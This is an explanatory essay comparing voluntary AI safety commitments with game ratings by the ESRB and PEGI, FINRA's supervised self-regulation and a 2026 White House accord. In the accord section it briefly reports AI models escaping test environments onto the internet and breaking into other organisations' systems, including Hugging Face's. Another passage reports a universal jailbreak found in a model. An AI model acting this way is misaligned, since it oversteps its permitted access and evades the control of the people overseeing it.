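# Industry self-regulation of AI safety and the record of the game ratings boards ESRB and PEGI

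## What self-regulation means and how the game ratings boards work

Self-regulation means that an industry's companies, or a body they set up, write and enforce the industry's rules. Advertisers, film studios and stockbrokers have all worked under some version of it. Since 2023 the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have taken a similar approach by making a series of voluntary safety promises. People disagree about whether such promises are enough, whether a government should supervise the industry's own bodies, or whether a public agency should do the job instead. They often cite video games as a precedent. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) has labelled games by age and content in the United States and Canada since 1994, and the Pan-European Game Information system (PEGI) has done so in most of Europe since 2003. The games industry founded both of these ratings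 boards, which label products so that buyers can choose among them.

### Four arrangements, by degree of public power

A company's own policy is the form of self-regulation with the least government involvement. The company writes the rules, judges whether it has kept them and can change them when they become inconvenient. Outsiders have little recourse beyond the general law against misleading customers or investors.

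In a voluntary industry body, companies agree on common rules and pay an organisation to apply them. No company has to join, but one that does signs a contract, and the body can then fine it or withdraw its label.

In supervised self-regulation, an industry body still writes and enforces the rules, but they bind every company in the trade, and a government agency can approve, change or replace them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority regulates American stockbrokers this way, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

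Government has the most power when a public regulator is in charge. The regulator writes the rules itself and can punish a company or stop a product, as the US Food and Drug Administration can with a new medicine.

Co-regulation falls between a supervised industry body and a public regulator. The law sets the duties, and the industry designs and runs the means of meeting them. For example, besides rating games, the ESRB runs a privacy certification programme approved by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, under the law Congress passed requiring companies to protect children's data online.

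People use these words loosely. Video Games Europe, the industry's European trade association, calls the ratings system "co-regulatory" in *PEGI*, whereas PEGI (2017) called it self-regulation in its annual report for 2015. By the definitions above, "self-regulation" fits better for most of Europe, because a publisher's duties come from a contract with the industry. The United Kingdom is an exception, since British law gives some PEGI labels legal force. In June 2026, PEGI (2026) still listed "Legal grounding for PEGI?" among its open questions.

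In AI, self-regulation mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, which companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build. Rules could cover several things these companies do. A developer can publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for (such as helping to make biological weapons or break into computer networks) and what it does if it finds them. It can run those tests before release, or let others run them. It can also submit to an external audit, in which an outside body with access to its models and records checks its safety claims. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot recall them. Game ratings work in a broadly similar way. A developer discloses the worst of what its product contains, someone else assesses the disclosure, and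 companies accept the result although, in most places, no law requires them to. The system has lasted for three decades, and in 2009 the FTC credited the ESRB with "the strongest self-regulatory code" among American media rating systems, a verdict the ESRB repeats on its website.

### The ESRB

The trade association of American game publishers, called the Entertainment Software Association (ESA) since 2004, founded the ESRB in 1994 after congressional hearings on violent games. The board is a non-profit organisation with its own staff, and it assigns ratings and enforces the industry's advertising rules. Patricia Vance, its president since 2002, told the ESA in an interview that she had found the job compelling for its public service and for its role in "helping to protect the industry from unnecessary regulation".

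Publishers pay the ESRB to rate boxed games. The board does not disclose its scale of fees, but some details emerged in 2017, when Sony began to require an ESRB rating for every disc made for its PlayStation consoles, including small collectors' editions. Kotaku's *New Rating Requirement Makes Life Harder* reported that the fee depended partly on a game's development budget, and that the board had just introduced a reduced rate of $3,000 for games that cost less than $1 million to make and already had a digital rating. One small publisher, Special Reserve Games, cancelled its disc edition of the shooter *Ruiner* after calculating that the rating would raise its cost of goods by 35 per cent. The fee hardly matters to a publisher that sells millions of copies. Digital ratings are free for developers because the online shops pay for them.

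An ESRB rating has up to three parts. The best known is the age category, of which the ESRB's *Ratings Guide* lists five.

| Category | Suggested age | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | All ages | Little violence, and that mild or cartoonish; mild language now and then |
| Everyone 10+ | 10 and over | More mild or fantasy violence; slightly suggestive themes |
| Teen | 13 and over | Violence with little blood; crude humour; simulated gambling |
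| Mature 17+ | 17 and over | Intense violence and gore; sexual content; strong language |
| Adults Only 18+ | 18 and over | Long scenes of intense violence; graphic sex; gambling for real money |

Content descriptors, of which there are more than 30, give the reasons for the category in a few words, such as "Blood and Gore". Interactive elements are notices about features unrelated to what the game depicts: whether players can talk to strangers, whether the game shares their location, and whether it sells things. One of them covers loot boxes, which are in-game purchases with random contents that the buyer doesn't know before paying. Interactive elements don't affect the age category, so a game with loot boxes can be rated Everyone, which is by far the most common rating. Vance put it at more than half of the ratings the board assigned in 2025, excluding mobile games, and Mature at around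 a tenth.

The publisher of a boxed game first fills in a questionnaire that ESRB staff call the Long Form. According to the ESRB's *Ratings Process*, the publisher describes all relevant violence, sex, language and gambling, along with the context, how the game rewards the player and how much control the player has. The publisher also supplies a video of typical play that includes the most extreme content, and must disclose any relevant material on the disc that players cannot normally reach. The ESRB asked Harris (2020) to write an oral history, and in *Part 6* Bill Garrity, the board's senior vice president of ratings, says that extreme scenes must come with their context. His colleague Rocco Buffalino adds that the board did not want "a decapitation montage" because raters needed to see what led up to the decapitations and why they happened. Staff then compare the written answers with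 the video.

At least three raters watch the material. In 2020 the board had two full-time raters and about five part-timers. It keeps their names secret, even from publishers, and forbids them to have any ties to the games industry. Each rater first writes down a rating alone. The raters then discuss the game, and each writes down a second rating. Garrity's reason for the first round was that people who have committed themselves on paper are less likely to "go along to get along".

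The foreman of the session, who is one of the raters, then takes the recommendation to Garrity and to the director of rating assignments, whose job is to know how the board has rated similar games. Garrity gave the example of a Second World War shooter with very little blood. If the board has rated such games Teen for 12 years and the raters now propose Mature, they have to explain what is different about this one. The staff can overrule the raters, though he said this happens very rarely. The managers who make the final decision are therefore publicly named, although the raters are anonymous.

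The publisher can accept the rating, or change the game and resubmit it, which restarts the process.

None of the raters has played the game at this point because, according to the ESRB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the board rates hundreds of boxed games a year and many take 50 hours or more to play. Testing comes after release, and for a boxed game it usually lasts four or five hours. The board's own accounts differ on how many games it tests. Vance said that testers check every boxed game, but the board tells parents that they check "many", and its description of the procedure states only that they "may" do so. Even if Vance is right, five hours is only a tenth of a 50-hour game. The system therefore depends heavily on the publisher's honesty, and the board can penalize publishers that fail to disclose relevant content. Since 2006 it has been able to fine them up to $1 million, and it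 can make them correct their packaging or withdraw advertisements. For digital games it mostly just corrects the label in the online shop.

### PEGI

PEGI started in April 2003. The trade association Video Games Europe, then called the Interactive Software Federation of Europe, created the system and says it did so at the request of the European Union's institutions. A Belgian non-profit company, PEGI s.a., runs it. In its first 20 years, PEGI rated about 40,000 games, and more than 2,800 companies signed up.

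Industry representatives dominate PEGI's management board. Of the 15 members that PEGI listed for 2015, six came from large publishers and console makers and seven from trade associations. The other two chaired PEGI's advisory bodies: a council of national representatives, many of them from ministries and media authorities, and a group of experts in fields such as child psychology and media. Fees follow the same principle as in America. Game Developer's *How paying for content ratings is hurting devs who release in Europe*, an article from the mid-2010s, described a scale based on the development budget and, unusually, on how much disk space the game took up. A small developer paid $300 to $400 per platform for a game of up to 450 megabytes and around $1,000 for a larger one.

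PEGI's age labels are 3, 7, 12, 16 and 18, and they come with eight content descriptors. Violence in a game rated 7 must be unrealistic or lack detail, but it can be more lifelike at 16 and 18. The labels only show the ages a game is suitable for, so football games carried a 3 for years even though they weren't meant for toddlers.

In June 2026 PEGI stopped basing age ratings only on the content a game depicts. Its criteria for new games now also cover in-game purchases, loot boxes, features that press players to return every day, and unrestricted communication with strangers. Engadget's *PEGI ratings for game releases in Europe will be age-restricted* reported that the football series *EA Sports FC* would go from a 3 to at least a 16 as a result. In America, the ESRB still lists the same features only in a notice beside the age category.

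A PEGI rating also begins with the publisher, which answers a questionnaire about the game's content. Software turns the answers into a provisional age label, and an outside administrator checks it. NICAM, a Dutch media classification institute, checks games with a provisional 3 or 7, and Britain's Games Rating Authority checks those with a 12, 16 or 18. If the administrator agrees with the label, it grants the publisher a licence to print it. If it disagrees, it has to explain why, and the publisher can appeal.

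Unlike the American raters, the British examiners play the game before they decide. Ian Rice, the authority's director general, explained in TechRadar's *The secret world of video game age ratings and banning games* that in their videos, developers "play their games really well, we'd rather they didn't". Examiners want to know what happens when the character falls into a pit of spikes or shoots the hostage. They get about a day with a test version and cheats that let them jump around in it. That version may be months away from the finished game, and Rice complained that developers sometimes remove the scene on which a rating was based.

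The boards also judge content differently. ESRB staff consider a scene's context and precedent, while PEGI checks whether the scene meets a written criterion. In 2021 Riot Games appealed against a 16 rating for *Ruined King*, arguing that the circumstances of an execution-style killing made it suitable for younger players. The complaints board answered that context plays no part in applying a criterion. PEGI's approach is easier to predict and check, but it can produce ratings that parents find silly, and then the criterion has to change. Under an older rule, any realistic-looking violence against humans meant a 16, even in a *Star Wars* game whose film equivalents had lower ratings. After research among parents, PEGI relaxed the rule for bloodless fantasy violence, and *Star Wars Jedi: Survivor* received a 12.

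Every publisher that uses PEGI signs a code of conduct, which covers labelling, advertising, in-game sales and the safety of online play. A complaints board handles complaints about ratings from publishers and consumers. Breaches of the code go to an enforcement committee. Half of its members come from the industry and half from the council, and the management board nominates all of them. The code sets higher fines for more serious or repeated breaches.

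| Level of breach | Example | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very serious | Hiding content that would have raised the age label | €100,000–250,000 | €250,000–500,000 | €500,000 |
| Serious | Leaving out such content through negligence | €5,000–20,000 | €20,000–50,000 | €75,000 |
| Administrative | Incomplete material, discovered before release | Up to €5,000 | €5,000–7,500 | €10,000 |

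The committee can also suspend a product from the system or have it taken off the market to be relabelled. A company that disagrees can go to a Belgian arbitration centre, and the penalty does not take effect until the arbitrators rule.

Actual penalties have been modest. In 2023 the committee fined the publishers of *Diablo Immortal* and *Hunt: Showdown* €5,000 each, one per cent of the maximum, for failing to disclose loot boxes. One of them, Activision Blizzard, was among the largest publishers in the world. Both had corrected their shop listings at once, which the code allows the committee to take into account. PEGI's list of cases since 2004, which includes these fines, also contains 37 contested or corrected ratings, of which 17 were unchanged, 15 were lowered and 5 were raised. All the reductions date from 2014 or earlier. PEGI says cases became rarer because each decision went back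 to its experts, who tightened the wording of the criteria.

### Automatic ratings for digital games

Neither procedure could scale to app stores. A few raters can watch videos of several hundred games a year, but after the iPhone and Android arrived, the number of new products ran into the hundreds of thousands. Vance called the threat to the boards "existential". In response, the ESRB, PEGI and other rating authorities, some of them government agencies, launched the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) in 2013.

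A developer who submits a game or app to a participating online shop fills in one questionnaire. Software applies each region's rules to the answers and produces an ESRB category for North America, a PEGI label for Europe and other ratings elsewhere. The developer receives the ratings immediately and for free. A TechRadar journalist tried the form on *Xenoblade Chronicles*, a game she knew well. She answered questions on topics including blood, sexual activity and swastikas, and got the correct rating, PEGI 12.

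Staff of the rating authorities afterwards check a sample of the results, which they choose using download figures, keyword searches and complaints, and they can correct a wrong label in the shop at once. By Vance's figures, 11 online shops and 9 rating authorities take part, and IARC has issued more than 20 million certificates to over 3 million developers. For nearly all of these products, a formula produces the displayed label from the developer's own description. Apple's iOS store and Steam, the big online shop for PC games, do not use PEGI ratings.

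### One game, two ratings

*The Punisher*, a 2005 action game about a Marvel Comics vigilante, went through the American rating process twice. The first version was rated Adults Only. Giant Bomb, a user-edited games site, attributes this to the violence of certain killings that use objects in the surroundings. The BBFC's *The Punisher*, a case study by the British film classification board, describes the rating as a severe restriction on sales because many large American retailers refuse to stock Adults Only games.

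The publisher could have accepted the rating and sold the game in any shop that would take it, but it chose to revise the game. The developers changed the camera angles so that the player no longer saw the whole of a killing, and the resubmitted game was rated Mature. GameSpot's reviewer, who played the released version, found that the camera pulled away and the picture turned black and white whenever he finished off a victim in an interrogation scene, although the game showed the headless body afterwards. The revision left the player's actions in these scenes much the same but changed what appeared on screen, which is what an ESRB rating measures. According to Giant Bomb, a small modification could restore the original scenes on the Xbox and PC versions.

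The ESRB did not order these cuts and had no authority to. It labelled a game, and console makers and shops had decided to attach commercial consequences to the label. The board has no legal power to forbid a release, and it does not aim to make games safe. When the ESA's interviewer asked Vance how the board ensures that games are safe and appropriate for younger players, she replied that "ESRB doesn't do that!" She said its task is to tell parents what is in a game so that they can decide, and that developers remain free to make what they like.

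By that standard, the boards reach most of their audience. In the ESRB's survey for 2025, 83 per cent of parents knew the ratings and 77 per cent said they checked them regularly. PEGI reports similar awareness in Europe, at about 80 per cent, but only half of the parents who recognise the labels say they have used them and always follow them. Both sets of figures come from the boards themselves and rely on parents' accounts of their own behaviour.

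In Britain, game ratings do more than inform buyers. When the Department for Culture, Media and Sport prepared the present system, it required a statutory basis for ratings from age 12 upwards and a power to refuse a game a certificate. The Games Rating Authority has held that power since 2012. By the time Rice spoke to TechRadar, it had used it once, against *Omega Labyrinth Z*, a Japanese role-playing game in which the player sexually arouses a character who looks like a young girl. A shop worker who sells an uncertified game, or sells a game to someone below its age label, risks a £5,000 fine and six months in prison. Trading Standards Wales' *Video recordings and games for sale and hire* confirms that the 12, 16 and 18 labels are binding on shops, while 3 and 7 are advisory. Ask About Games' *PEGI Ratings Offer Parents Much More Than Age Limits* points out that the law does not cover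 downloads, where console makers apply the labels voluntarily.

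## The case for leaving AI safety to the industry

American law gives ESRB ratings almost no backing, and supporters of self-regulation count this in the board's favour. The games industry faced hostile hearings in Congress, founded the ESRB, and never came under a federal ratings law. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent games to minors, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, described the ESRB's system, cited the FTC's praise for it, and concluded that California had not shown a substantial need for a law on top of it. People who want legislators to stay out of a new technology can therefore point to an industry that regulated itself well enough for the Supreme Court to count this as a reason against legislation.

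Several groups now make a similar case for AI. President Donald Trump opposes new safety rules and says the companies "have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly drafted the promises that six companies signed with Trump in September 2026. Juan Londoño and Kevin Frazier write about AI for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. BBB National Programs, a non-profit that runs self-regulation for American advertisers, has applied its method to AI in hiring. In 2023 it published principles worked out with large employers and a procedure for certifying products against them. The ESA, which founded the ESRB, has also taken part in the debate, answering a White House call for views on reforming the federal rules that affect AI (*ESA Files Comments on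 White House Office of Science and Technology’s Request*, 2025).

### Knowledge and speed

Supporters argue that developers are best placed to make their models safe because they know them better than anyone in government does. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump said the models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to get into them.

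In a 2026 Fortune article, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives examples of how companies have used this knowledge. Google's DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts before it released AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Microsoft has internally reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive AI use since 2019, and in one it refused to put facial recognition on police body cameras. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its most capable model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Gadinis adds that the European Union's AI Act largely copied structures companies had already built, and he argues that regulators learn from the industry's practice, not the other way round.

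One of his own examples complicates the argument. OpenAI gave its model GPT-5.5 to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, before launch. OpenAI may well have understood the model better than the institute did, but the institute still found a serious weakness in it, a universal jailbreak, which is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request.

An older argument for self-regulation is speed. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained a first set of voluntary safety promises from AI companies. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, welcomed them in *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US Strike the Right* (2023), arguing that governments and companies can create and refine such promises much faster than laws. Supporters can now cite the House task force on AI, which published its recommendations in December 2024. By September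 2026, according to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson was telling reporters that technical progress had made them obsolete.

Game ratings support this argument too. The boards and their partners built their automatic rating system for app stores without an act of Congress. But a company that can tighten a rule in a week can loosen it just as quickly, and AI companies kept their 2023 promises unevenly.

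### Borders, small companies and free speech

A national regulator's powers mostly end at the border, while a developer can build the same safeguard into a model wherever people use it. Private coordination has already produced an automatic ratings system that covers several continents. In accounting, according to Gadinis, more than 140 jurisdictions now require financial reporting standards that began as a project of the profession's own bodies. AI has nothing comparable yet. All six companies that signed the September promises are American, so for the moment American self-regulation, much like American law, does not bind a Chinese developer.

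Supporters also worry about the cost of a licence. A large developer can afford lawyers, test reports and months of waiting, but a start-up often cannot, so licensing may protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. In *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, Frazier (2026) would limit new governance to two situations: clear market failures that hold back AI adoption or research, and legal uncertainty that prevents important development. The ESRB's free digital ratings show that an industry scheme can be cheap for small firms, but it charges for rating boxed games, and the publisher of *Ruiner* found the fee expensive.

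In August 2026 the White House agreed a voluntary testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, and kept its contents private. The framework involves no licence, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller labs were unhappy about it. A start-up cannot prepare for a test if it doesn't know what the test contains, so private rules can also favour large companies, particularly when those companies helped to write them.

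The last argument is that an agency with the power to punish a chatbot's developer could use it to influence the chatbot's answers about elections, religion and war. Londoño (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. He considers limits on the government as urgent as limits on the companies. The *Brown* decision gives this argument some legal weight, because the court treated video games as protected speech and held California to the strictest standard of review. The argument is weaker for other safety rules, such as those on whether a model may help someone make a pathogen or break into a hospital's computers, because they have little to do with political opinion. Even so, an official who can delay a product on safety grounds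 can also use that power to quietly pressure its developer about political content.

Londoño opposes secret arrangements between companies and officials. In August he criticised the White House's testing framework because the government published neither the criteria nor the results. In an extract in the Cato Institute's *Cato's Londoño* (2026), he asks how the public is supposed to know that a model has no serious problems, and whether a company that makes a false safety claim but still gets government approval remains liable for the damage. On this view, a government that endorses companies without showing its evidence may be worse than one that stays out, because its approval could shield them from blame.

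### An independent standard without a White House regulator

Gadinis shares the fear of political control but asks more of the industry than Trump does. Three days before Gadinis's article appeared, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, which Gadinis took as a warning. Gadinis reads *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2026, as leaving every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House, so an AI agency would be too. Even an industry body that reported to the Treasury would answer to an official whom the president could fire at will. Gadinis thinks this explains why the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all said they want rules and yet fear the regulator.

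Gadinis does not think the companies' internal systems are enough, because "nobody independent checks that the process happened". OpenAI had designed its non-profit board as a check on its chief executive, but in his account the check failed as soon as the two came into conflict. He therefore wants a written standard for frontier developers and a corps of auditors to verify that each company has met it.

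His model is international accounting. In 1973 the profession's own bodies set up a committee in London to write accounting standards, and for a quarter of a century it was, in his word, a club. The Securities and Exchange Commission then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 reformers made the board independent of its industry funders. Members now worked full-time, could no longer belong to an accounting firm, and received their pay from a separate foundation they had no say over. Since 2009 a group of public authorities, including the Commission, has held a veto over who sits on the board, but no other power.

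This idea demands more than ordinary self-regulation, and its history supports leaving an industry alone less than it first appears to. The accountants had run their club for 25 years before they made it independent, which they did because a government agency had something they wanted. Somebody would have to put the same pressure on AI developers. If every likely American agency answers to the president, as Gadinis argues, the president would also have a large say in whether a new standards board gained recognition and on what terms. The veto over appointments raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Still, being able to block only board members would give a government much less control over a developer than being able to block a model.

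### The September accord

Twelve days after Gadinis's article, Trump and the heads of several AI companies met at the White House and signed a document with one page of text and one of signatures. Its official title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Duball and Londoño call the document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

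Dario Amodei signed the accord for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Zuckerberg pitched the idea to Trump at a state dinner for Chinese president Xi Jinping and then wrote the draft. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. This matters because other businesses reach AI models through the two companies' large cloud services, so both could act as gatekeepers.

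The accord has four parts, which the signatories call layers of controls and auditing. It contained no dates at first, but on 3 December 2026 the companies agreed to a timetable at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Layer | What each company promised in September | Timetable from December |
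|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
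| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The first layer includes a promise to stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways. Three signatories had recent reasons to make it. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the intended environment.

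The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the text leaves open making the four steps law later. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort.

The main objection is that companies face no consequences for breaking their word. Duball found no enforcement mechanism, and the December timetable didn't add one. The timetable also left a large gap in auditing, the layer that matters most to outsiders, because a company can meet its deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on New Year's Eve, even if the auditor takes three years to report. The companies also promised only to "aim" for the board meeting. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding'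 AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the developers remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly concludes that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it.

The accord is weaker by this measure than the game ratings that supporters of self-regulation cite. PEGI and the ESRB can fine a publisher that hides content, but no organisation can fine anyone under the accord. For now it amounts to six companies' own policies, which share an outline.

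Zuckerberg defended the accord as a start, telling reporters that it is not "the only thing we will ever do". The December meeting gives him some support, since within ten weeks the companies had gone from a page without dates to a public timetable. In January anyone will be able to see whether a company has missed a deadline, which makes a broken promise more embarrassing. Huang argues that companies have a commercial reason to care, because "safety is how trust is earned". Trump said the government would catch people who misuse AI, and he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. As Duball points out, he left out the FTC, which normally pursues companies for misleading the public.

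A safety failure can also expose a company to expensive lawsuits, even though the accord contains no fines. OpenAI already faced a class action over its models breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic warned prospective investors that it might face large and unpredictable legal claims.

These answers show that the companies have reasons to behave well. They do not substitute for audits, because a lawsuit or criminal investigation usually comes after the harm, while an audit is meant to find the fault beforehand. A fixed date for the first completed audit would have been little burden to the companies if they meant to finish one soon.

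Supporters also disagree about what the accord is for. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasts the views of David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and Amodei. Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and treated the job as done, whereas Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start". Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, takes a position somewhere between theirs, calling the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

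### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Auditors need standards to audit against, and the accord lets each company start with its own minimum standards. Three of the signatories had already begun to plan a body that could write common ones. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic. The idea came from a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers.

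The three companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled because a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they had decided to go ahead without the government. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

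Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, summarises reports that the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors. Certification would help with a weakness in the accord, which lets a company hire any auditor it likes. The auditor would at least have to meet a standard that its client had not written alone. Shared rules on reporting incidents would also let outsiders compare developers.

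Not every developer wants such a body. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported that Zuckerberg had advised Trump against it. Zuckerberg went on to draft an accord that leaves each company in charge of its own controls. The two schemes therefore represent different ideas of self-regulation as well as different stages of it. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, also objects, and accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them and whose interests they would protect. His objection resembles the small-company argument against licensing, but the threat he sees comes from the industry's own body.

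The comparison with FINRA also makes the plan look stronger than it is. FINRA has compulsory membership and a government supervisor. The new authority would have neither, so Meta could stay out. Its structure would be closer to the ESRB's, but console makers and large shops refuse most games that lack an ESRB rating, and the reported plan includes no equivalent for AI models.

As of late September, the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and had considered several well-known figures for chief executive. They had not yet set out what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules.

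## The case for an industry body supervised by government

Supporters of supervised self-regulation also want the industry to write the safety rules, but they would make those rules compulsory and give a government agency final authority over them. Their usual model is FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers. By the summer of 2026, the heads of several AI companies and at least one member of Trump's cabinet were interested in copying it.

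### How FINRA works

A firm that trades securities for customers in the United States has to join FINRA, since no other body can register it. In April 2026 FINRA had 156 large members and 2,847 small ones, as well as mid-sized ones (FINRA, *Election Notice*, 2026). Members' fees pay for its budget of $1.3 billion, which is almost as large as that of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The budget figure comes from *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), in which Mark Thomas, then a Harvard law student, proposed the same arrangement for AI.

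FINRA's rules cover matters such as how brokers treat customers, supervise employees and keep records. A minor rule change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, though the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A major change needs a period of public comment and then the SEC's approval, which together often take a few months. FINRA also inspects its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently, which ends its business as a broker. A firm that disagrees can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Games publishers face nothing comparable, because PEGI and the ESRB can fine them only under contracts the publishers signed.

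FINRA's board has between 22 and 25 governors: the chief executive, ten industry governors and at least 11 public governors. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium and large firms. The board itself appoints the other three and all the public governors, from candidates that its nominating committee recommends. Public governors therefore represent the public only in the sense that they have no significant business ties to member firms. An industry governor can chair the board, and in April 2026 the chair was Scott Curtis, chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James Financial. Even so, industry has a much smaller share of the seats on FINRA's board than it had on PEGI's in 2015.

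The SEC had less control at first. In the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, Congress left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, and it soon extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges. Those brokers formed the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". According to a Cato Institute article on FINRA, the private bodies turned out to have left gaps in their policing, and in 1975 Congress made more of their rules and disciplinary decisions subject to SEC approval or review. Congress also gave the SEC more power to alter those rules, issue its own and enforce the law directly.

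The public majority on the board came out of a later scandal. In 1994 it emerged that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding price quotes in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at their customers' expense. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), the SEC found in 1996 that the dealers' association, which then owned Nasdaq, had not policed the market properly and that dealers had undue influence over its regulatory work. The settlement required substantial independent representation in the association's governance.

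### From a law student's article to the White House

Thomas argued that competition gives AI developers a reason to cut corners on safety, even if all of them would prefer not to. A developer that spends longer on safety tests releases its model later and loses customers to faster rivals. A rule that binds every developer removes this disadvantage. Rivals that agree among themselves to be more careful may also break antitrust law, but a statute could exempt them, as it does for brokers. Most leading developers already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that coordinates work on risks, and Thomas suggested that Congress turn it into the AI industry's equivalent of FINRA.

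He gave the example of a new model that scores above a set level on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer would then have to run further tests before release and, if the results were poor, fix the model or hold it back. If the developer released it anyway, the industry body could suspend the model and impose a fine with the force of federal law. If the body did nothing, the supervising agency could go to court itself.

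AI companies got a practical reason to take an interest in such a body in June 2026, when the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's most powerful models under export controls. Anthropic had to disable the models and negotiate for two and a half weeks without any established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* quotes Hassabis calling the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

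Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published the same month, proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, to verify developers' safety practices before they release frontier models in the United States. At first, annual audits would check only whether each developer had followed its own published safety framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would also attest that it had followed its framework. Audits against common standards would come later. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, and developers could respond to the findings before the report became final and went to the FARO in confidence.

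Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is also helping to decide what counts as an AI problem. The FARO would deal with dangers to national security and public safety, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, while existing or amended laws would cover chatbots' effects on children, privacy and work. This division is sensible in that a body that recruits specialists in a few dangers is more likely to be good at dealing with them. But it also means that the new body would not cover most of the harm that people now complain about.

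In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Hassabis asks for a standards body under federal oversight that would test models for abilities such as hacking and for signs of deception. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

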